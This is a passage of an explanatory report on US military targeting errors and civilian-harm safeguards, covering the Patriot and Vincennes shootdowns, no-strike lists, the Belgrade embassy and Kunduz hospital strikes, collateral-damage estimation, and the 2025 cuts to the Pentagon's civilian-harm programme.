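The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. Errors that are rare per sortie become a large share of engagements when friendly aircraft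 vastly outnumber enemy missiles, and crews trained for heavy missile attacks had little reason to expect this.

### Design fault or operator error?

The initial verdict on the Vincennes shootdown was that the automation had worked properly and the operators had made the mistakes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported this verdict when Fogarty's findings leaked, and his report does call Aegis's performance excellent. The proposed reprimand over the F-18 shootdown follows the same reasoning.

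*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues instead that contractors often consult a system's operators only after the main design is fixed, which "set end-users up to fail". Its clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed in 1991 to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. The battery's timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long without restarting it.

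The design explanation is stronger for Patriot, where the system reported a nonexistent missile in both cases. On the Vincennes, an experienced officer had the correct altitude in front of him but did not look at it. Yet Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow its selected target, which suggests that the lack of these features contributed to the shootdown.

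A crew that relied more on its computer would probably have spared the airliner, while a more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado, so the two cases do not support a general rule about trusting machines. Both crews needed a quick way to check their belief against a separate source, such as a call to the control tower at Bandar Abbas or a data link to battalion headquarters. The Vincennes investigators noted that US ships had too few civilian-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to air traffic controllers at the same time.

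The Secretary of Defense approved Fogarty's display and training recommendations in August 1988. Crist had already rejected another proposal, for a standard warning beginning with the aircraft's transponder code, because he thought the wording the Gulf command had since adopted was good enough. The rules of engagement stayed the same. Crist also sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to verify his information, but the Secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

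After the Tornado loss, the head of Royal Air Force Strike Command called for a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to the encrypted transponder system, which was already known to perform poorly in exercises. It also recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

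In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army then had Hawley's laboratory study the problem, and Hawley led the effort to improve vigilance among Patriot crews. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its operators to supervise it, which is a different job from controlling a weapon by hand. In 2017 he wrote that the Army still did not fully understand why a mode designed for nuclear missiles at the edge of space was poorly suited to the crowded airspace where Patriot operates.

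## Outdated target records and no-strike lists, 1991–2016

Planners may have weeks to identify a building before attacking it, whereas air-defence crews had about a minute to identify an aircraft. But planners often know the building only from a database, and an entry can be wrong for years before anyone relies on it.

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering there. US planners had put the building on their target list as a military command post. The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* includes a joint no-fire list from that war, which named places to spare. But such a list protects only sites that someone has identified as civilian, and planners who know a building's function may still not know that civilians are inside.

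### How the two lists are built

The clearest public description of the US system is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which took effect in December 2015. Target records come from analysts looking for something of military value. The same database holds no-strike entries, which exist because somebody reported a civilian site that the military had no interest in attacking.

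The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps data on schools, embassies, places of worship and aid organisations, and its medical intelligence centre does the same for hospitals. An analyst at the regional command or task force checks each nomination to the no-strike list, and the regional commander approves the list. Civilian agencies such as the State Department should report where they operate, but the instruction does not bind them. A good entry includes the outline of the site and how long its occupants are likely to stay.

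Comparing the target list with the no-strike list will not expose an error like the one suspected at Minab, where a target record apparently still described a school as a barracks. If nobody has reported the school, it won't be on the no-strike list. A building can also stay on the no-strike list after an embassy has moved out.

The instruction's current-data requirement covers only images. Images used to estimate civilian harm should be no more than 90 days old, though the task force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. According to a footnote, the limit does not set a standard for refreshing the database. A planner can therefore meet the requirement with a month-old image and a ten-year-old description of the building it shows. The image may show a new playground, but it may not show that an office block has become an embassy, because the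 building can look the same from above.

The rule for civilian sites inside military bases is better. Each site needs its own entry, and staff must assume it has a civilian function unless they confirm otherwise. The attacker therefore bears the burden of proof, but only after someone has noticed the site.

When a site loses its protection through military use, the regional commander or a delegate may approve an attack on it. For hospitals, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite a stricter rule from the First Geneva Convention, under which protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning and that warning has been ignored.

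### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In March 1999, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, CIA officers proposed attacking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. The agency did not usually choose targets, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), this was the only one it picked in the campaign. The proposal led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the agency's director, George Tenet, acknowledged to a House committee that the CIA had no written procedure for its officers to follow.

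The officers had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but guided bombs need coordinates. They consulted local maps from 1989 and 1996 and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps showed the directorate, or the Chinese embassy at its new location. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the 1997 map still placed it in the old part of the city and showed an unnamed building at its new site.

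One officer then estimated the location from house numbers. The fullest description of the method is by Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, the account that Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave to the Chinese government:

1. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses on the 1997 map: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
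2. He drew parallel lines from those addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. Where each line crossed the street, he assumed that the house numbers were the same as at the other end of the line.
4. From those numbers he worked out where number 2 should be.

This method works only if parallel streets are numbered the same way, with odd and even numbers on the same sides and in the same sequence. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade. The army teaches the technique to soldiers who need a rough position in the field, and it is too imprecise for bombing a single building in a city. The officer placed the headquarters at the site of the Chinese embassy, on a side street about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

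At three CIA meetings on the proposal, nobody explained or questioned the method. The file sent to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff treated the location as established. They focused on the target's military value, the choice of weapon and the risk to neighbouring buildings. Nobody outside the Defense Department then examined the file, an omission Pickering called a further mistake.

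The database checks could not have caught the error. Reviewers compared the coordinates in the file with those in the database, but a mapping analyst had entered the database coordinates from the same estimate used in the file. Reviewers also searched for sensitive sites near the target, but the "no-hit list", as it was then called, still had the Chinese embassy at its old address about four miles away. Analysts had not compiled that list independently of the target database, so the outdated address appeared in both. Satellite images showed no flag or seal on the building.

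The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade telephone book, the diplomatic list and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had copied it into a targeting database. US officials had visited the embassy several times. Some CIA employees also knew where it was, but nobody asked them. Tenet told the committee that the databases were designed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that maintaining them was often the first work cut when staff were short.

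He argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. It probably would have, but only because the building was an embassy. If the officer's lines had met at an ordinary office block, even a perfect no-strike list might not have included it, and the bombs would have killed whoever worked there. Updating the list would not have corrected the method the officer used to locate the target.

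### The officer who doubted the target

One intelligence officer suspected an error. He had learned of the proposal by chance and remembered information from several years earlier that put the directorate a block away. According to the CIA, he telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May to tell the officer responsible for the target of his doubt. That evening he found information that tended to support him. When he left for a training course on 6 May, he had not passed it on and did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

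He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to earlier, and a second officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but people in Europe recalled thinking he meant that it still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. No senior officer heard about the problem in time to intervene.

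Shortly before midnight local time, a B-2 bomber flown from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and wounded 20 people by the US count, or 21 by China's.

The officer who doubted the building's identity never suspected that it was an embassy, but his doubt was reason enough to delay a strike on a fixed building. He had no power to suspend the strike, and no procedure put a strike on hold when an analyst objected. He could only telephone colleagues and hope that one of them would act.

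### China's response and the reforms

The Chinese government did not believe this account. The Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* describes the explanations Pickering brought to Beijing in June 1999 as "anything but convincing". China demanded a fuller investigation and severe punishment of those responsible. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded, and later $28 million for damage to the embassy.

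Wikipedia's article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* reports that two European newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, concluded in October 1999 that the attack was deliberate. It also reports that the CIA dismissed one officer.

A mistake seems the more likely explanation, although it looks suspicious that a faulty estimate landed on an embassy that was missing from every list. The US account is specific and embarrassing to the agencies that supplied it, and a method that missed by 300 metres was bound to pick out one of the directorate's neighbours. Pickering responded to the suspicion by saying that some of the database errors dated from 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war, and that the United States needed China's help to end it. His first point explains why the checks failed but not how the building came to be chosen, and for that the public has only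 the word of the government that dropped the bombs.

The United States published new maps of Belgrade and corrected its databases. Its mapping and defence intelligence agencies set up faster procedures for urgent updates, and government agencies were told to report whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved. The United States also promised to ask other governments and organisations where their buildings were. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Hamre (1999) pledged that the Pentagon would change its targeting procedures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had a separate no-strike policy by June 2007. Their *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced it with a single instruction that also covered damage estimates.

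These changes were meant to get correct locations into the database, but they did little to help an analyst who had doubts on the day of a strike.

### The hospital in Kunduz

The no-strike list was wrong in Belgrade. The hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was correctly listed, but the people who fired on it did not have the list.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) had run a trauma hospital in Kunduz since 2011. The Taliban captured the city on 28 September 2015, and US special forces fought their way back in with Afghan troops two days later. By the night of 2 October they were holding the police headquarters and had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), released with many deletions, reconstructs the airstrike that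 followed from interviews and the aircraft's recordings.

Afghan forces planned to clear a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service, with support from an AC-130 gunship, a converted transport plane that circles a target and fires from its side. The US ground commander was about 500 metres from the compound and could not see it. He relied on coordinates and a description from the Afghans, which a US soldier acting as air controller radioed to the aircraft. The crew did not know that neither the commander nor the controller could see the target.

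The gunship had moved to a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field. The camera operator searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the objective, and the controller confirmed it about 15 seconds later.

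The navigator then reported nine men in the compound. The controller answered that the Taliban held it, so the nine were hostile. He was thinking of the intelligence compound, but the crew were watching a hospital. The investigators found that declaring the men hostile in this way directly violated the command's guidance.

The crew had one good chance to discover the mistake. Once the aircraft was directly over the city, the camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the real target. He told the others that it looked like a prison and that he wanted to be certain before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy" but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field, not that they now led to a different compound.

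The crew asked for a description. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. One crew member later wrote that this had made them "100%" certain. Shortly before firing, the navigator asked whether the target was the T-shaped building, and the controller, who had never seen it, confirmed that it was.

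All the answers in these exchanges came from the same Afghan description, partly through an interpreter, so the repeated questions were not independent checks. The crew set aside the coordinates, which were the more precise evidence, because of a reading taken from the wider orbit. They had seen nobody carrying a weapon, and the camera operator remained uneasy, complaining that the controller was being "very vague".

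The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing. At any point they could have read the coordinates of the compound on their screen to someone with access to the no-strike list. The US had known the hospital's location for almost a year.

| Date and time | Where the information was | Why it did not protect the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2014 | US Central Command's no-strike database lists the hospital | Staff did not consult the list when they wrote and approved two plans for retaking the city |
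| 29 September–1 October 2015 | MSF and a UN office send US headquarters the coordinates, which also reach the gunship's parent command | Nobody loads them into the aircraft |
| 2 October, 18:47 | An officer emails the crew a file showing the hospital | The aircraft's data link fails before the email arrives, and nobody tries the radio |
| 3 October, 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to headquarters | The crew uses the wrong radio procedure, headquarters does not acknowledge, and firing begins within a minute |
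| 3 October, 02:19 | MSF starts telephoning US officials | Commands take almost 20 minutes to realise that the gunship is firing on the hospital |

The crew would normally have received maps and a briefing before the flight. But they took off 69 minutes early, because another aircraft had used up its ammunition defending the ground force, and they carried no chart of protected sites. The early launch was reasonable because troops were under attack, but it left the crew dependent on a single email for the no-strike list.

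The gunship fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes and destroyed the main building. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol easily visible to the crew at night. A lit emblem might have helped, but the hospital had already given its location to several US headquarters.

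### Discipline and reform after Kunduz

General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, accepted that some of his personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen faced possible discipline through administrative measures such as reprimands and removal from command. The U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) says the failures were not a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that this conflicts with some interpretations of international law. MSF, quoted in Noema, called the lack of meaningful accountability a worrying signal to other armed forces.

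Campbell also rejected many of the investigators' general findings because, in his view, they did not concern the immediate cause of the strike. That is a narrow way to learn from an attack that the investigators attributed to leadership failures at many levels over several days.

Campbell's reforms addressed the right weakness. According to U.S. Central Command, aircraft now carry the no-strike list in their computers from take-off, so the crew still has it if the data link fails. Campbell also ordered a review of the targeting process and extra training for more than 9,000 people, and his command gave MSF a direct line to its operations centre. However, the onboard list helps only if the crew checks the building on the screen against it, and the crew at Kunduz had stopped trusting the coordinates.

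The no-strike list included the hospital but was incomplete. MSF had sent the coordinates of four sites in Kunduz on 29 September, but according to the U.S. Forces-Afghanistan report, the other three were not added until 23 October, almost three weeks after the attack.

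## Casualty estimates, approval by rank and civilian-harm staff, 2002–2025

The planners of the Belgrade strike and the crew over Kunduz misidentified their targets. In an ordinary strike, planners believe they know what the target is and must estimate how many civilians near it the weapon will hurt. The US military issued its first joint manual for making that estimate in 2002. The estimate helps a commander judge whether the harm would be excessive and determines how senior the person approving the strike must be.

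### The five levels

Since 2009 the method has been part of the same instruction as the no-strike list. It uses a "collateral effects radius", the distance from an explosion at which the risk to civilians falls below a set limit. An analyst draws a circle of this radius around the target and checks it for homes, schools and other civilian sites. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the radius smaller.

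The table follows the 2015 edition for guided weapons.

| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional US weapon, with a few exceptions | Almost any weapon |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a general type | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target building | That warhead with a delayed fuze |
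| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier, when some civilian harm seems unavoidable | An attack whose casualty estimate is within the threshold, sometimes only by day or only by night |

A low result still allows some risk. At the first three levels, the limit is a 10% chance of serious injury to a person standing in the open in summer clothing. If 50 people stood at the distance where the risk reaches that limit, the expected number of serious injuries could be almost five. At level 4, the limit is 1% structural damage to a neighbouring building, because the method assumes that people indoors are hurt mainly when the building collapses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that debris thrown by the blast has been a significant hazard in practice and that its effects had not been characterised.

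Some targets go to level 5 whatever the radius shows, including sites with both military and civilian uses and chemical plants that could release a toxic cloud if hit.

Troops or aircrew with little time can make a "field" estimate, usually spoken over the radio. The instruction describes this as a degraded form of the method. Someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst.

### The casualty formula

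At level 5 the analyst calculates a number for each civilian building that the weapon may affect:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected area is the floor space within the radius, counting every storey. The number of people comes from regional tables of typical occupancy for schools, shops, apartment blocks and other buildings by day, by night and during special events. If analysts have watched the building and know how many people use it, they should use that figure instead.

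The casualty factor is either 1.0, for people outdoors and any building that reaches into the inner half of the radius, or 0.25, for one that reaches only the outer half. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings, includes any human shields and rounds up.

If a weapon affects 10,000 square feet of a school with 20 people per 1,000 square feet, the affected area contains 10 × 20 = 200 people. The table shows how the estimate depends on the school's position and its entry in the database.

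| How planners understand the building | Casualty factor | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A school near the target, partly in the inner half of the radius | 1.0 | 200 |
| A school near the target, only in the outer half | 0.25 | 50 |
| The target itself, with both military and civilian uses | 1.0 | 200 |
| The target itself, a barracks | None | 0 |

The formula estimates casualties, meaning people killed or injured, not deaths alone. The jump from 50 to 200 is also artificial, because moving the aim point by a few metres can cut the estimate by three-quarters without making the pupils four times safer. Planners are right to move the aim point away from a school, but when the new estimate is just under a limit, the commander should ask how close the building is to the line.

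The barracks row is the most dangerous. If an outdated record describes the school as a barracks, the 200 people inside count as soldiers and are left out of the calculation. If no other civilian site is nearby, the analyst gets a low result at level 1 and never applies the formula. If that one database field mentioned even partial civilian use, the analyst would have to treat everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence showed otherwise, and the estimate would be 200 instead of zero.

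A correct record can also change when an attack happens. If only the daytime casualty estimate is above the threshold, the analyst adds the restriction "Night attack only", which could save every pupil in a school next to a real military target.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a mix of science and art, and warn commanders not to treat its output as a casualty count. It does not cover:

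- people walking or driving past whose presence planners cannot predict;
- weapons that malfunction or miss by more than the expected error;
- secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off a store of ammunition, according to the 2015 edition;
- direct-fire guns and smaller aircraft weapons, for which no estimate is required.

In 2009, the last exemption applied to aircraft weapons smaller than 105 millimetres. The December 2015 edition extended it to 105-millimetre guns, the largest weapon on AC-130 gunships like the one that had fired on the Kunduz hospital two months earlier. The Joint Chiefs' reason is that the danger from such guns depends more on where the rounds fall than on the size of each explosion. That is true of a gun, but it does not address the risk that the crew will mistake one building for another.

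The largest gap is misidentification. Both editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction require positive identification before the analysis can start, but the 2015 edition makes clear that the analyst only confirms that somebody else has identified the target. A footnote in that edition adds that most incidents of collateral damage result from mistaken identity. The US military therefore relied on earlier checks to prevent the more common cause of civilian harm, and its detailed method addressed only the less common one.

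The 90-day limit on the age of images also became less strict. An analyst without a recent enough image may still produce an estimate but must tell the commander about the added risk.

### Thresholds and who may approve

The analyst then compares the estimate with the civilian casualty threshold, which the US military called the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value (NCV). If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the commander can approve the strike. If it is higher, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless they have delegated that power.

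A threshold is in effect an advance waiver that lets a commander accept up to a certain number of expected civilian casualties without seeking approval. Only a designated person can accept more. The threshold does not change the law, which prohibits an attack expected to kill even one civilian if the target is trivial.

Each operation's rules of engagement set the thresholds. These rules are usually secret, so the public figures come from officials' remarks to the press. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders said that any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. They reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. Planners may have dropped the worst proposals before they reached him, but otherwise the requirement did little beyond putting a senior official's name on the decision.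 In 2016, officials said that the threshold in some parts of the war against Islamic State was ten expected civilian deaths. Israeli forces have used their own thresholds in Gaza.

Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that General Lloyd Austin was known for giving flexibility to field commanders whose strikes exceeded the threshold. Austin later became Secretary of Defense and set up the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme.

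The Pentagon dropped the cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that setting such a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. But a published or widely known number can start to look like an allowance, and a single figure for a whole theatre does not reflect how much each target matters. Holewinski's argument seems stronger, because a commander without a number still has to make the same judgement but is less likely to be asked about it.

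Neither side of this debate addresses the case of a civilian building mistaken for a barracks, because a casualty threshold only catches harm that planners already expect. If they estimate zero civilian casualties, the strike falls below any limit and whoever approves routine strikes can authorize it.

The current edition of the instruction, CJCSI 3160.01C, is classified. The method is still in use, since a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the instruction and the casualty worksheet as teaching materials.

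### Estimates and actual deaths

The Pentagon maintains that its process for estimating collateral damage is rigorous and that it updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. But it has also said that statistics on the method's accuracy are impractical. Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, told Defense Daily that he strongly disagrees and that such statistics are necessary because of the "differences we observe between predicted and actual collateral damage outcomes".

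Lewis's case should also appeal to commanders. Defense Daily reports that if the method overestimates harm in some kinds of strike, correcting it would let them attack targets they now avoid. Correcting it would also save lives if it underestimates harm in other kinds.

Checking casualty estimates against actual casualties requires an accurate count after the strike, which is hard to get from the air. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. If Khan and Gopal were even roughly right, using the coalition's count would have made the estimates look far more accurate than they were.

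In 2015, Dutch air strikes on a car-bomb factory in Iraq ignited a nearby munitions store. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the explosion killed at least 70 civilians and wounded hundreds, and that the public did not learn that the Netherlands was responsible until 2019. An estimate that counts only the direct effects of the bombs dropped would miss nearly all of that harm.

Large errors of this kind may matter more than the average. The US air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, according to the Pentagon's annual report as described in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Two strikes caused most of the deaths. A method could estimate casualties accurately for almost every strike in such a campaign and still fail to predict most of the deaths.

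### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the US evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a Toyota in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had followed the Toyota for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing a car bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

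General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings in November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. The people watching the car had been told to look for a white Toyota, and they interpreted its driver's actions as those of a bomber. Said also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child could easily miss it.

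Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. He suggested using a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view of a target.

His legal finding is open to dispute, because the duty to verify a target depends on what was feasible, and eight hours of watching the car may have allowed time for more checks. But his explanation of the mistake fits the evidence. The watchers had plenty of data, all of it recent, so a rule on the age of intelligence would not have helped. They needed somebody with a reason to look for another explanation for what they saw, or a quick way to find out who Ahmadi worked for.

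### The civilian-harm programme

The Biden administration built up its civilian-protection staff after this strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. In December 2023 the Pentagon turned the policy into a standing instruction, DoD Instruction 3000.17. The instruction set department-wide rules for reducing civilian harm, according to Myers (2023) in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*.

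The plan added specialist staff to the existing procedure. It placed advisers in the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and study information on strikes. It also added red teams, which were meant to challenge a target's identification before an attack, and required commands to record and report civilian harm in a common form so that the department could learn from it.

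Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes the advisers' daily work. They helped planners verify that targets were military sites and helped compile no-strike lists. They also advised on where civilians were concentrated and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

This was the first part of the US system aimed directly at the problem in the Joint Chiefs' footnote. Its most valuable element was probably the advisers' picture of civilian life around a target, because it could draw on sources outside the target database. But the advisers' review of targets, though it had become routine, was never mandatory, so a commander could approve a strike without it.

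Straight Arrow News reported that about 200 people once worked on the programme. Accounts of the center's size range from about 30 to 40 staff.

### The cuts of 2025

Soon after becoming Secretary of Defense in January 2025, Pete Hegseth asked the military's top commanders to choose among three options for the programme: cut its staff by 65% but keep it running, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. ProPublica reports that nine commanders chose the first option. Two others, responsible for nuclear weapons and for cyber operations, refused all three and asked to keep the full programme.

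Hegseth did not offer the commanders the option of no cuts, and nine of the eleven accepted the smallest reduction he listed. ProPublica's statement that "every commander rebuffed the idea" therefore slightly overstates the result. But none of the eleven supported the cut he then made. A 65% cut would have left about 70 of 200 people, while the actual cut of roughly 90% left fewer than 20.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, argued for keeping its entire civilian-harm staff, which ProPublica puts at 16. It warned in a memo that cuts would make US strikes less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Los Angeles Times reports that the command's team was nevertheless cut from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a few of the posts to help with the war in Iran, according to Straight Arrow News. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams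 reviewed the school at Minab before US missiles hit it.

Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept, says that the Pentagon also stopped developing a database of incidents in which US forces harmed civilians. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to report casualties to US Southern Command, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to deal with them. Without such reports, nobody can compare estimates with outcomes, as Lewis called for.

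### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth argues that restrictions make US forces lose time, lives and victories. "No more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement," he told a gathering of generals and admirals. Early in the war with Iran, he promised "no stupid rules of engagement" and said, "We fight to win, and we don't waste time or lives", according to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*.

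Other Pentagon statements have been less combative. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the department considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and "remains committed" to its responsibilities. According to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defence official claimed that the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence for commanders, gives civilians a "better layer of protection".

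Critics reply that the programme helped US forces fight. Ten Democratic senators, led by Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Hegseth that misidentified targets waste munitions and that civilian deaths damage alliances and prolong wars. Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, told Michigan Public that protecting civilians is a legal requirement for a modern army. Wes Bryant, who used to run the center's assessments of civilian harm, believes Hegseth kept a few staff mainly so he could claim to be following the law.

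Hegseth's argument about rules of engagement does not really apply to the advisers he removed. Those rules determine when troops may fire, while the advisers mostly helped planners find out what a building was and who was near it. Even a commander who wants to fight aggressively gains nothing from a missile that hits the wrong building. The stronger case for the cuts is that lawyers, intelligence agencies and targeting staff already have these duties, so a separate team could duplicate their work and slow it down, but those offices were also in place for the strikes in Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul. Software can search far more files than ten people can, but it protects civilians only if some of those files come from outside the target database or if it warns users that a record is old.

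The number of lives the programme saved is harder to estimate. The United States fought few large air campaigns between the 2022 plan and the 2025 cuts, so the programme was never fully tested. The deaths in Yemen came soon after Hegseth took office, but that campaign was also much more intense than those just before it, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two causes. The commanders' memos are better evidence, because the commanders ran the operations and had little reason to defend a programme that hindered them.

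### Legal status in 2026

The action plan and the 2023 instruction are Pentagon policy, so the department's leaders can change or cancel them without asking Congress. Both seem to remain formally in force, but with too few people to carry them out.

A 2019 law directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and Congress later gave the center a basis in statute, which a Secretary of Defense cannot repeal. In spring 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the cuts may have broken laws meant to protect civilians, according to RecentlyHeard. Lawmakers made a similar charge in July (Rose 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). No court appears to have ruled on whether the cuts were illegal.

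A Pentagon official responded that the programme was undergoing a "strategic reassessment" and would continue to meet Congress's requirements. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring up to half of the posts it had cut. Restoring half would bring the staff to roughly 110, based on the figures above, compared with the roughly 70 that would have remained under the option most of the commanders chose in 2025. Hegseth had not yet signed the proposal.

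## Advance warning in practice, 2006–2026

An advance warning can lower a strike's casualty estimate by giving people near the target a chance to leave. The warning works only if civilians receive it, believe it and can act on it. Most of the evidence comes from Israel, which has warned civilians by leaflet, telephone, small munitions and social media in its wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran.

### What makes a warning effective

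Article 57 requires an "effective" warning but does not define the word. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, a legal scholar at Oxford, says in DW's *Israel, Hezbollah evacuation orders* (2024) that a practical test is whether the warning allows civilians to move away from danger. To pass, it has to reach the people at risk, name the place, leave enough time and point to somewhere safer. Failing one of these can make it useless, as with the radio calls to Iran Air 655 on a frequency that airliners do not normally receive.

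An Israeli warning issued in February 2026 met most of the test's requirements. According to The Media Line's *IDF Issues Evacuation Warning to Lebanese Villages Ahead of Planned Strikes* (2026), the warning marked two buildings in red on maps of two Lebanese villages and told people in and around the buildings to move at least 300 metres away. Most people can walk that far in about five minutes, but the warning did not give a time for the strikes.

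Civilians who stay behind keep their legal protection, and the attacker must still count them when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. Some cannot leave. A woman in Beirut told Amnesty International that she spent a night of bombing on a bathroom floor because her sick mother needed carrying down from the sixth floor. Michael Schmitt, a law professor quoted by DW, points out that warnings help attackers legally, since the law is less likely to prohibit an attack when fewer civilians are near the target, though this applies only if the civilians have actually left.

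### From leaflets to numbered blocks

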